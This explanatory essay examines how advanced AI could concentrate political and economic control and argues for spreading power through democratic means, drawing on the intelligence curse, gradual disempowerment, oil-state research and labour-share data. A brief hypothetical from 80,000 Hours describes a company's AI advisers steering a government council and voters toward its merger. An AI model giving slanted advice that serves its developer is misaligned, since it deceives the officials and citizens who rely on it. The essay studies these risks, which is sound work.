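# Spreading political and economic power as a safeguard against AI-enabled concentration of control

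## What it means for power to be concentrated or spread

Control is concentrated when a few people make most of the important decisions and others cannot remove or overrule them. Dictators have come close to this within single countries, but even they have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take over much of what those people do. A small group of officials, company leaders or owners might then run an economy and a state without many others' cooperation. One proposed safeguard is to keep political and economic power spread across society by democratic means, such as taxes, public ownership, competition law, publicly funded computing, and legal limits on companies and governments.

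Only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations study this danger, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Much of the literature is conceptual, and experts disagree even about how power would most likely become concentrated.

### Power to do things and power over people

Power can mean the ability to do something, such as a vaccine laboratory's ability to prevent a disease, or power over people, such as a court's ability to send them to prison whether or not they agree. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers both by defining power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others", a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber.

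Anyone who wants to do something on a large scale has usually had to pay or persuade a great many people. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Those people have leverage because they can withhold work, taxes, votes or obedience until the powerful listen. A workforce of AI systems would increase its owner's power to do things while removing one of the main limits on the owner's power over people.

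Economic power is the ability to get things done or influence others through income, property and control of production. Political power is the ability to make and enforce rules that bind other people. Public power is the capacity of a democratically accountable government to tax, own, regulate, buy and compel. A dictatorship can do these things too, but its capacity does not count as public power because its citizens cannot vote it out.

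The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four kinds of power by their source. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised force, and political power from running a state. One kind of power can be used to gain another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges of very rapid technological progress, describes how Russia grew from a modest regional state in the mid-1500s into an empire with fifty times the territory by 1900, partly because it had better military technology. Russia used its military power to gain political rule over land, which supplied people and raw materials. The modern Russian state still draws strength from that land after several changes of regime.

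People can rarely convert one kind of power fully into another. A senior police official can ruin a citizen's life and still have no easy way to become rich or admired. This difficulty helps spread power, because people who hold one kind usually have to bargain with people who hold another.

### The present distribution of power

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies in the world at the end of 2025. Its figures come from V-Dem, a dataset at the University of Gothenburg to which more than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute. The report defines an electoral democracy as a country with free, fair and recurring elections and universal suffrage, where the winners really govern, parties form and compete freely, and speech, media and civil society are free enough to keep the contest reasonably level. Of the 87 democracies,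 56 meet only this standard, and the other 31 are liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also hold the executive in check. Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 2.2 billion people, 26% of the world's population, live in democracies of either kind.

The number of liberal democracies has fallen since 2009, when there were 45, and the United States dropped out of the group in 2025. American elections scored about as well as before, but the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third on V-Dem's scale in a single year, to their lowest point in over a century.

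No country produces most of the world's output, and the ranking of economies depends on the measure. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in India than in the United States. Market exchange rates, which lack that adjustment, are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, including advanced chips. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a graphic based on IMF projections, lists the United States at $31.8 trillion of a $123.6 trillion world economy. Коваленко's *World’s largest economies in 2026* reports the same projections, with China at $20.7 trillion and India at $4.5 trillion.

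| Country | Share of world population, 2025 | Share of output at purchasing power parity, 2025 | Share of output at market exchange rates, 2026 (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 17.5% | 19.6% | 17% |
| United States | 4.3% | 14.6% | 26% |
| India | 18.2% | 8.2% | 4% |

(At market rates the United States slightly exceeds the quarter of world output that 80,000 Hours gives as the most any country earns.)

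Companies are far smaller. Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in $680 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours calculates is about 0.6% of world output. That overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms made, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. The three richest men in the world together own around $1 trillion. That is a huge sum when more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, but the world economy produces over a hundred times as much every year.

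AI is a much narrower industry. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. 80,000 Hours attributes this to cost, citing an estimate of $480 million to train one model, Grok-4. These companies rely on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, Stead and Hobbs report, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems need. These shares matter to the extent that other industries, armies and governments come to depend on AI, since a large market share does not by itself let a firm rule anyone.

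### Three routes to concentrated control

80,000 Hours describes three routes by which AI could concentrate control: seizure of institutions, economic dominance, and damage to people's ability to understand events.

Seizure means using AI to take over an existing government, army or company. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a plotter normally needs many helpers, but loyal AI systems could replace those helpers. A successful takeover would still fall short of the extreme case of concentration, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

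A company or country could also grow so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a toy calculation to show how a small lead can become overwhelming even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t^n), and the leader has a head start of c on this curve. The leader is then larger than the follower by a factor of e^((t+c)^n − t^n). If n = 1, growth is exponential and that factor stays at e^c. If n = 2, the growth rate itself rises, and a head start of c = 1 makes the leader about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2.

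The calculation leaves out imitation and the other ways followers can catch up. According to 80,000 Hours, an actor could outgrow the rest of the world only if it started with more than half of world output, was willing to give up gains from trade, tightly controlled the spread of its technology, and did not fear that factions inside it would later copy the strategy. No country is near half of world output now.

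Damage to public understanding is the least studied route to concentrated power. Companies and officials may hide what their systems can do. Events may move so fast that only people with the best AI can follow them. Citizens may rely on AI advisers that favour, by design or by accident, the companies that built them, and lobbyists could use AI to tailor their arguments to each legislator. 80,000 Hours doubts that any of this would produce extreme concentration on its own, but people can't organise against a concentration of power if they don't know it is happening.

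The routes reinforce one another. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies the systems that advise a government council on AI. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Voters who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest. The company gains wealth and political influence without a coup.

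AI may not concentrate power. The capabilities that matter here, such as persuasion or AI research, could plateau, or AI might not speed up its own improvement enough to give one developer a lasting lead. Competition could keep strong models in many hands. Voters, courts and the media also have power today and will try to keep it. Some concentration could reduce other dangers, since a sole developer would face less pressure to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours takes these points seriously but still ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it says it is highly uncertain about the problem's scope.

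### Why obedient AI would not remove the danger

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Even if researchers solve it and every system does exactly what its operator wants, the operator may want to rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates this case from failures of alignment, stating that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended".

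Obedience would make an AI workforce valuable to an autocrat. Dictators today depend on supporters who administer the state and put down uprisings, and who can desert or overthrow them. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about company leaders, who have had to rely on boards and senior executives. Perfectly loyal AI would free both dictators and company leaders from that dependence. Unreliable AI would be less useful to them, and 80,000 Hours notes that people who seek power may hesitate to deploy systems that could turn on them. Solving alignment would remove that deterrent, unless developers also train their systems to refuse unlawful orders.

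General prosperity does not mean that power is spread, since a government could pay everyone a generous income and still be impossible to remove. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of regaining it, and they allow that this could happen amid material plenty. Their definition covers humanity as a whole, but it applies equally well to a majority controlled by a few.

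### How seriously experts take it

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all three.

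The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

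Power centralisation had a mean severity of 3.47 under business as usual, 0.02 behind the three risks tied at the top. The average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), falling to 11% with pragmatic mitigations. For competitive dynamics (races between developers or states), it fell from about 17% to 7%, so the experts seem to expect these mitigations to do less against concentration of power. When all the panel members picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to the 26.8% who included weapons and cyberattacks.

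The 18% covers more than the chance that a few people end up controlling the world, because the category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality. A financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of a year's world output, counted as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Power centralisation was among the risks the experts disagreed on most, because they lacked historical cases to base an estimate on. The results are a reason to look for a remedy, but they don't support any particular one because the researchers did not ask which mitigations would work.

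### The safeguard as a chain of claims

The case for spreading power by democratic means needs three claims to hold:

1. AI weakens people's leverage.
2. Public power can replace the leverage that people lose.
3. Public power must itself be divided.

Whether AI weakens people's leverage depends on how far it replaces their work and obedience. One version of this worry is the "intelligence curse", the hypothesis that income from AI will give governments and firms less reason to invest in people. If human work stays essential to production, most people keep their bargaining position and the case for a new safeguard is much weaker. A falling labour share, the part of national income paid for work, could be an early sign that people are losing leverage.

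People who can no longer bargain with their labour could still use public power by electing a government that taxes, owns assets and regulates on their behalf. This requires a government that voters can remove, which only about a quarter of the world's people have. The government must also act in time. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast progress could make elections too slow to have much influence, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them further.

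A government strong enough to direct AI companies is also attractive to anyone who wants to rule. 80,000 Hours points out that more oversight of the companies could make it harder for their executives to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Elections alone may not stop officials from seizing power. By Nord and colleagues' measures, the quality of elections in the United States held steady in 2025 while the legislature lost much of its ability to constrain the president.

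## How automation can make rulers and employers less dependent on people

AI could weaken people's leverage over employers and governments in four steps: it replaces human work, income shifts from workers to owners, the state relies less on taxing wages, and strikes and tax resistance become less effective.

### From cheap machines to weak strikes

Machines have taken over particular tasks for centuries without making people dispensable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of the calculator, which did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. They expect AI to take over that judgement too, which would leave displaced workers with fewer kinds of work to move into.

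How far automation shifts income from workers to owners depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. In the standard model with a constant σ, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is proportional to (w/r)^(σ − 1), where w is the wage and r is the cost of capital. Suppose workers start with 60% of income and the cost of capital then halves relative to wages. If σ = 1, workers keep their 60%. If σ = 0.5, people and machines mostly complement each other, and the workers' share rises to about 68%. If σ = 2, firms replace people readily, and the workers' share falls to about 43%. The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that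 AI agents push the overall σ above 1 because they are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations.

Firms will probably reduce hiring before they turn to mass layoffs. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect large office-based companies to cut entry-level hiring first, then shrink from the bottom up as AI improves. They imagine a system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A company that kept its juniors out of loyalty would lose business to rivals that did not. Physical work would change later because robots lag behind software. Kulveit and colleagues add that people have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, and firms have less reason to train them, so skills could decline before machines can fully replace workers.

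If AI replaced workers, government revenue would come increasingly from company profits. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. If that share grew large enough, a government would lose little when citizens refused to pay income tax. Strikes would also become weaker, since an employer would lose only the output that AI couldn't supply.

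### Democracy as a bargain struck under threat

During the nineteenth century, most Western elites gave the vote to people who then used it to redistribute income. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites did this to prevent unrest and revolution.

If an elite keeps power and promises the poor more money, the poor have little reason to trust it, because threats of revolution come and go and the elite has every reason to stop paying once the crisis is over. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because it changes who will decide on future payments. The elite can also choose repression. Cochrane, in *Thought Provokers*, quotes a book in which the two economists list the threats that push an elite towards one choice or another: strikes, demonstrations, riots and, in the extreme case, revolution.

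A calculation much simpler than the economists' own model illustrates why automation matters to this bargain. Let L be the output that people could withhold and p the chance that they manage to act together. An elite that refuses every demand expects to lose p × L, so it gains by granting any demand that would take less than that from it. With p = 0.5 and L = 60, it will concede up to 30. If AI can replace nine-tenths of that output, L falls to 6 and the elite will concede only up to 3.

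Better organisation can't make up for a loss that large, because even if people were certain to act together (p = 1), the limit would be 6. AI might also lower p, because automated surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grow. The cost of repression sets a separate limit. If an elite can reliably crush a revolt at a cost of 2, it will never concede more than 2.

The calculation leaves out several things that favour ordinary people. A revolution threatens the elite's lives and property as well as its output, and an angry crowd can damage a data centre even if its members have no jobs. Some rulers care about their citizens. Another explanation of democracy, besides fear of the poor, is that groups growing rich may demand a share in government to protect their property from the state.

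### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after people partly because people bring in taxes or profits, and partly because they can threaten the position of those in power. A government that taxes wages has an interest in schools, roads, honest courts and small businesses because these make its citizens more productive. Software companies have given their engineers free meals and laundry because they needed to recruit and keep them. If AI produces the income instead, such spending no longer earns a return, a problem Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

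The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many such countries are rentier states, which get their income from a resource instead of from taxes on their people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

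If most people had no income, someone else would have to buy what the economy produced. Drago and Laine argue that governments, companies and very rich people could trade land, energy, computing and robots among themselves in pursuit of their own aims, which might include territory, security or a colony on Mars. Such an economy could grow with hardly any ordinary customers, but it would have to be very different from today's, since Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP.

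Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader hypothesis, called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, and would fail if they neglected people too badly. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that use more AI outcompete those that use less.

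Economic disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may grow richer through dividends or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though total output is enormous.

The two accounts differ most over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly fear a small group who own or govern AI and have no reason to share its benefits. Kulveit and colleagues think even this group could lose control. An executive who insists on reviewing every AI decision may lose to a competitor who doesn't, and a minister may come to rely on AI advice that nobody in the department can check. Spreading ownership of AI widely would therefore deal with much of the intelligence curse but do less about gradual disempowerment,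 because each new owner would face the same pressure to delegate.

Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in redistribution by government. A state funded by its citizens' taxes depends on those citizens. If it taxes AI companies instead and pays everyone an income, "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". The payments would solve an economic problem while making people more dependent on politics.

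Both accounts are arguments about incentives, with little direct evidence behind them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could reduce demand for what AI companies sell, or lead voters, while they still have the means, to elect a government that slows these companies down.

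### Evidence from oil states

If income that doesn't depend on citizens makes governments neglect them, oil states should be less democratic than other states. In the best-known test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after he allowed for income and other differences. The pattern extended beyond the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments bought off opposition with low taxes and high spending, they spent more on internal security, and their citizens were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs where demands for democracy often arise.

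Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparisons between countries can confuse the effect of oil with older differences. For example, a country with weak institutions may remain a dictatorship and develop no industry except oil, without the oil having caused the dictatorship. They therefore assembled much longer historical series to test whether each country became less democratic as its reliance on resources grew, and compared its path with that of resource-poor countries in the same region. Growing reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

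Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series mixed two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil. Then producing countries nationalised their industries, prices soared, and the money went to governments. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data with this change in mind, they found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. The reply is persuasive because the theory concerns income that governments receive. It also narrows the finding to oil helping existing autocrats stay in power, rather than turning democracies into autocracies.

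Autocrats also use oil income in very different ways. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. In the bargaining model's terms, Omanis could withhold little of the oil income, but their rulers still had to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive AI-assisted surveillance and cheap armed drones.

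Norway is the usual counterexample. Its public wealth fund, which the government owns on behalf of its citizens, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The country is among the richest and happiest in the world. It had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

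This is encouraging for AI, since several of the countries with leading AI companies are democracies. But Norway is a weaker test than it looks. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, against 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still do the country's work and pay most of its taxes, so they never lost their leverage. Norway is evidence that good institutions can manage a windfall, but no democracy has yet faced the situation the intelligence curse describes, in which most citizens are no longer needed.

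### Labour's share of income

The labour share of income is falling in the United States, a possible early warning that workers are losing leverage. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

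The other common American measure of workers' share covers only nonfarm businesses. It stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. The fall continued in the third quarter of 2026, when the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, or a little under one percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The worldwide decline is much more gradual. The International Labour Organization estimates the 2024 share at 52.3%, as Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* reports, and UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports its finding that the share had fallen 1.6 points since 2004.

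| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | At least half in every year from 1929 to 2025 | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| US labour share, nonfarm business | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| World labour income share | About 53.9% (2004) | 52.3% (2024) |

Most of the decline in the American labour share came too early for AI to have caused it. The share hovered around 63% for much of the post-war period and began its sustained fall in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics. The bank's economists found that the drop since the pandemic, to 1.6 points below the earlier level, resembled those in previous business cycles. Like the drops around the two previous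 recessions, it came entirely from changes within industries, not from a shift towards industries that employ few people.

Some of the fall in the labour share reflects how income is recorded. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline in the corporate sector comes from business owners who, for tax reasons, now take as profit what they used to take as pay. Tariffs also distort the most recent figures, because they raise the measured value of output but the money goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. Prakken's calculation for Haver Analytics, which leaves out such taxes, shows that the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

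Scheid (2026), however, in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*, calls technological change, and AI in particular, a leading contributor to the decline in workers' share since the pandemic, but doesn't estimate how much it contributed. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. Prakken's figures don't cover the falls in the second and third quarters of 2026, so AI may have begun to contribute since. Until someone separates AI's effect from those of inflation, tariffs and older automation, it is reasonable to estimate that its contribution is small and possibly zero.

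So far, the evidence on jobs points to effects in one group of workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a research review, describes a 16% relative fall in employment after ChatGPT's release among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction about entry-level hiring, though other researchers doubt that AI caused the fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* judges claims about harm to particular groups premature. An earlier Danish study, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises, linked a survey of workers to official records and found no broad transformation of the labour market.

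A lower labour share also does not mean that shareholders receive the difference. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, points out that rents and production taxes have grown faster than wages since 2015. Dividends and interest grew by 52%, less than the 68% growth in wages and salaries. The profits that companies kept to reinvest grew fastest, by 168%. This fairly corrects claims about who is spending the money, but it is less reassuring about power, because retained profits still belong to shareholders and managers decide how to use them.

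The labour share is a poor measure of how much output would be lost if people refused to work. American workers receive about half of national income, but if they all stayed at home tomorrow, output would fall by far more than half. This larger loss is L in the bargaining model. It will stay high as long as production needs people at some essential point, even if their share of income shrinks. The labour share could therefore fall a long way before people lose the power to strike, and its recent decline does not prove that they are losing it.

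### Why power may stay spread by default

The most direct objection to this argument is that human work will keep its value. People may remain better at some tasks, and if production can't do without those tasks, wages for them could rise sharply as everything else becomes cheap. Customers may also prefer a human teacher, nurse or priest. Even if AI were better at everything, computing power would be limited, so it could be profitable to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people.

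The argument from limited computing is the weakest of these. It implies that people will have useful work to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett's reasons why it might not: a vast supply of AI labour could push down the value of all labour, owners of scarce inputs such as land could capture more of the income, and people need food and housing while AI systems do not. The argument from essential tasks is stronger. Simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which both Drago and Laine and Kulveit and colleagues use, suggest that wages depend heavily on whether AI can eventually do every task. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that share falls sharply and then levels off, wages drop but later recover.

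Rising wages would therefore not prove that the danger had passed. Leverage would belong to the workers who do the tasks that had not been automated, so high wages for them would not protect everyone. If 5% of the workforce were indispensable, their strikes would be powerful, and the other 95% would depend on their goodwill.

Drago and Laine answer the point about teachers differently. They say parents may want human teachers, but governments will have no incentive to fund schools. Their argument assumes governments educate children mainly as an investment. Voters also want good schools because they love their children, and a government that has to win elections can't ignore that.

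A second objection relies on competition. Several companies may offer similar AI, which would push prices towards cost and give users most of the benefit. Rival states would limit one another's power, and the owners of energy, land, chips and factories would each hold something that AI developers need. Regulation, unions, high costs and caution would slow adoption and give other institutions time to respond. The 1990s offer some precedent. A few technology companies made the first gains, but cheaper software soon raised productivity across the economy, and wages followed. Roytburg, who recounts this history, adds that AI may not follow the same timetable because it needs far more capital.

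This is a good reason to doubt that one company or person will end up controlling everything, unless AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. It is a much weaker reason to expect ordinary people to keep their influence, because power could be divided among ten thousand owners and everyone else could still have no say. Competition also pushes firms to replace workers faster, since a firm that keeps people on when machines are cheaper loses customers. Competition can lower prices, but low prices help only people who have an income.

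Democracy is a better answer, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter produces anything. Retired people can't halt an economy by striking, yet rich democracies pay them pensions, and governments that cut those pensions risk being voted out. The bargaining illustration can include this leverage. If q is the chance that voters remove a government that ignores them, and V is what its leaders would lose by removal, the limit on concessions becomes (p × L) + (q × V). With L down to 6 and p at 0.5, votes restore the original limit of 30 if q = 0.5 and V = 54.

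Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives this objection some support, since it holds that the vote was extended to bind the elite after the threat of revolution had faded. But *A Theory of Political Transitions* also argues that democracy may fail to take hold because redistribution gives the rich a reason to mount a coup, especially in very unequal societies. Automation could increase that inequality while removing workers' ability to resist a coup by refusing to work. Pensioners have also always had working children and neighbours who would defend their right to vote.

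Existing democracies therefore have an advantage, as the oil evidence also suggests, but only while q stays high. Voters must be able to find out what their government is doing, choose between candidates who do not all depend on the same wealthy backers, and count on incumbents who lose to leave office.

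## How wealth from AI turns into political influence

Voting can make up for workers' lost bargaining power only if money does not largely determine who runs for office and what the winners do. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, cites an estimate that AI added $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that fortunes in the trillions would give their owners outsize political influence. He and his six co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that the rich can systematically outbid ordinary people for influence over politicians and the media. The extent of this advantage depends on the kind of influence they are trying to buy.

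### Campaigns, lobbying, media and supply

Candidates need money to become known, so they listen to people who supply it. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group randomly described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors.

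Voters are the main limit on what campaign money can achieve. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on how people voted in general elections was zero. Campaigning did more in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. A donor who wants to change who sits in Congress should therefore spend in primaries.

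Lobbyists supply legislators with information, arguments and sometimes the text of a law. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and its partners found that over eight years, American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from interest groups' model bills, and more than 2,100 became law. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only slightly, yet earned firms an average return of over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to them. If a rule is worth $10 billion to a company, $50 million of lobbying pays for itself by moving the odds half a percentage point in the company's favor.

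Rivals and inertia both limit what a lobby can achieve. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side often failed, largely because defenders of the status quo usually win. This is less reassuring for AI, because much of the industry wants to stop new rules, which favors the status quo. Legislators who lack technical staff also depend more on what companies tell them. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, urge policymakers to rely less on the industry's view.

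Owning a news outlet gives a rich person influence over what voters hear. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) compared local television stations bought by the Sinclair group with other stations in the same markets. After the purchase, the acquired stations covered more national and less local politics, their coverage moved to the right, and they lost a few viewers. Competing outlets help limit an owner's influence, but changes to a social platform's ranking are harder to detect than changes to a news broadcast, because outsiders seldom have the data. The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to fix this by giving approved researchers a right to that data.

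A supplier can also gain influence without paying anyone. Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that market power can become power to set rules once hospitals, banks and ministries run on a few companies' models. He points to Europe, which leads the world in regulating digital markets but buys most of its AI infrastructure from outside. A minister will hesitate to punish the firm that runs the benefits system if doing so might mean switching the system off. Governments can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier and the means to switch. They also have leverage as customers and lawmakers.

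### Whose preferences become American policy

The best-known evidence that wealth affects policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and scored how far major interest groups were for or against it. They then used a regression to estimate how much each of these three factors mattered when the other two stayed fixed.

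The government was more likely to adopt a proposal when affluent people or interest groups supported it, but support among average citizens had almost no effect of its own. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, compared with about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured.

Critics have challenged the statistical inference that average citizens have no influence. Average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things (the correlation between their preferences is 0.78), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In a regression with only those two variables, this correlation would make the variance of each estimate about 2.6 times as large as it would be if the preferences were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.78²)). Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's model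 tends to underestimate average citizens' influence. Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) argued that middle-income people usually get what they want anyway, since the affluent want it too.

J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien tried a simpler test in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that majorities of the rich and the middle class took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%.

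The count behind that apparent near-equality treats a split of 51% against 49% as a disagreement, just like much wider splits. Gilens had already looked at proposals where the groups' support differed by at least ten points, and there policy still followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle. The evidence therefore points to unequal influence, though the degree is disputed. It is also of little use for judging the influence of billionaires, because a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012. The full model explained only around 7% of the variation in outcomes, and its data end before the Supreme Court opened the way to unlimited outside spending in 2010.

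### Inequality and democratic erosion

Concentrated wealth could damage democracy even if the rich never pay to influence legislation. In *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), Eli Rau and Susan Stokes examined why elected leaders in some countries undermine courts, the press and fair elections. They compared democracies worldwide since the mid-1990s, controlling for national wealth and other differences. Economic inequality was among the strongest predictors of where and when democracy eroded, across several measures of inequality. Unequal democracies were at risk even if they were rich or long established.

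Their explanation is that voters who believe the system has failed them may tolerate a leader who attacks its institutions, and that inequality deepens the party divisions that make such a leader acceptable to their own party. If AI widens inequality, it could raise this risk even with campaign laws strict enough to keep every donor out of politics.

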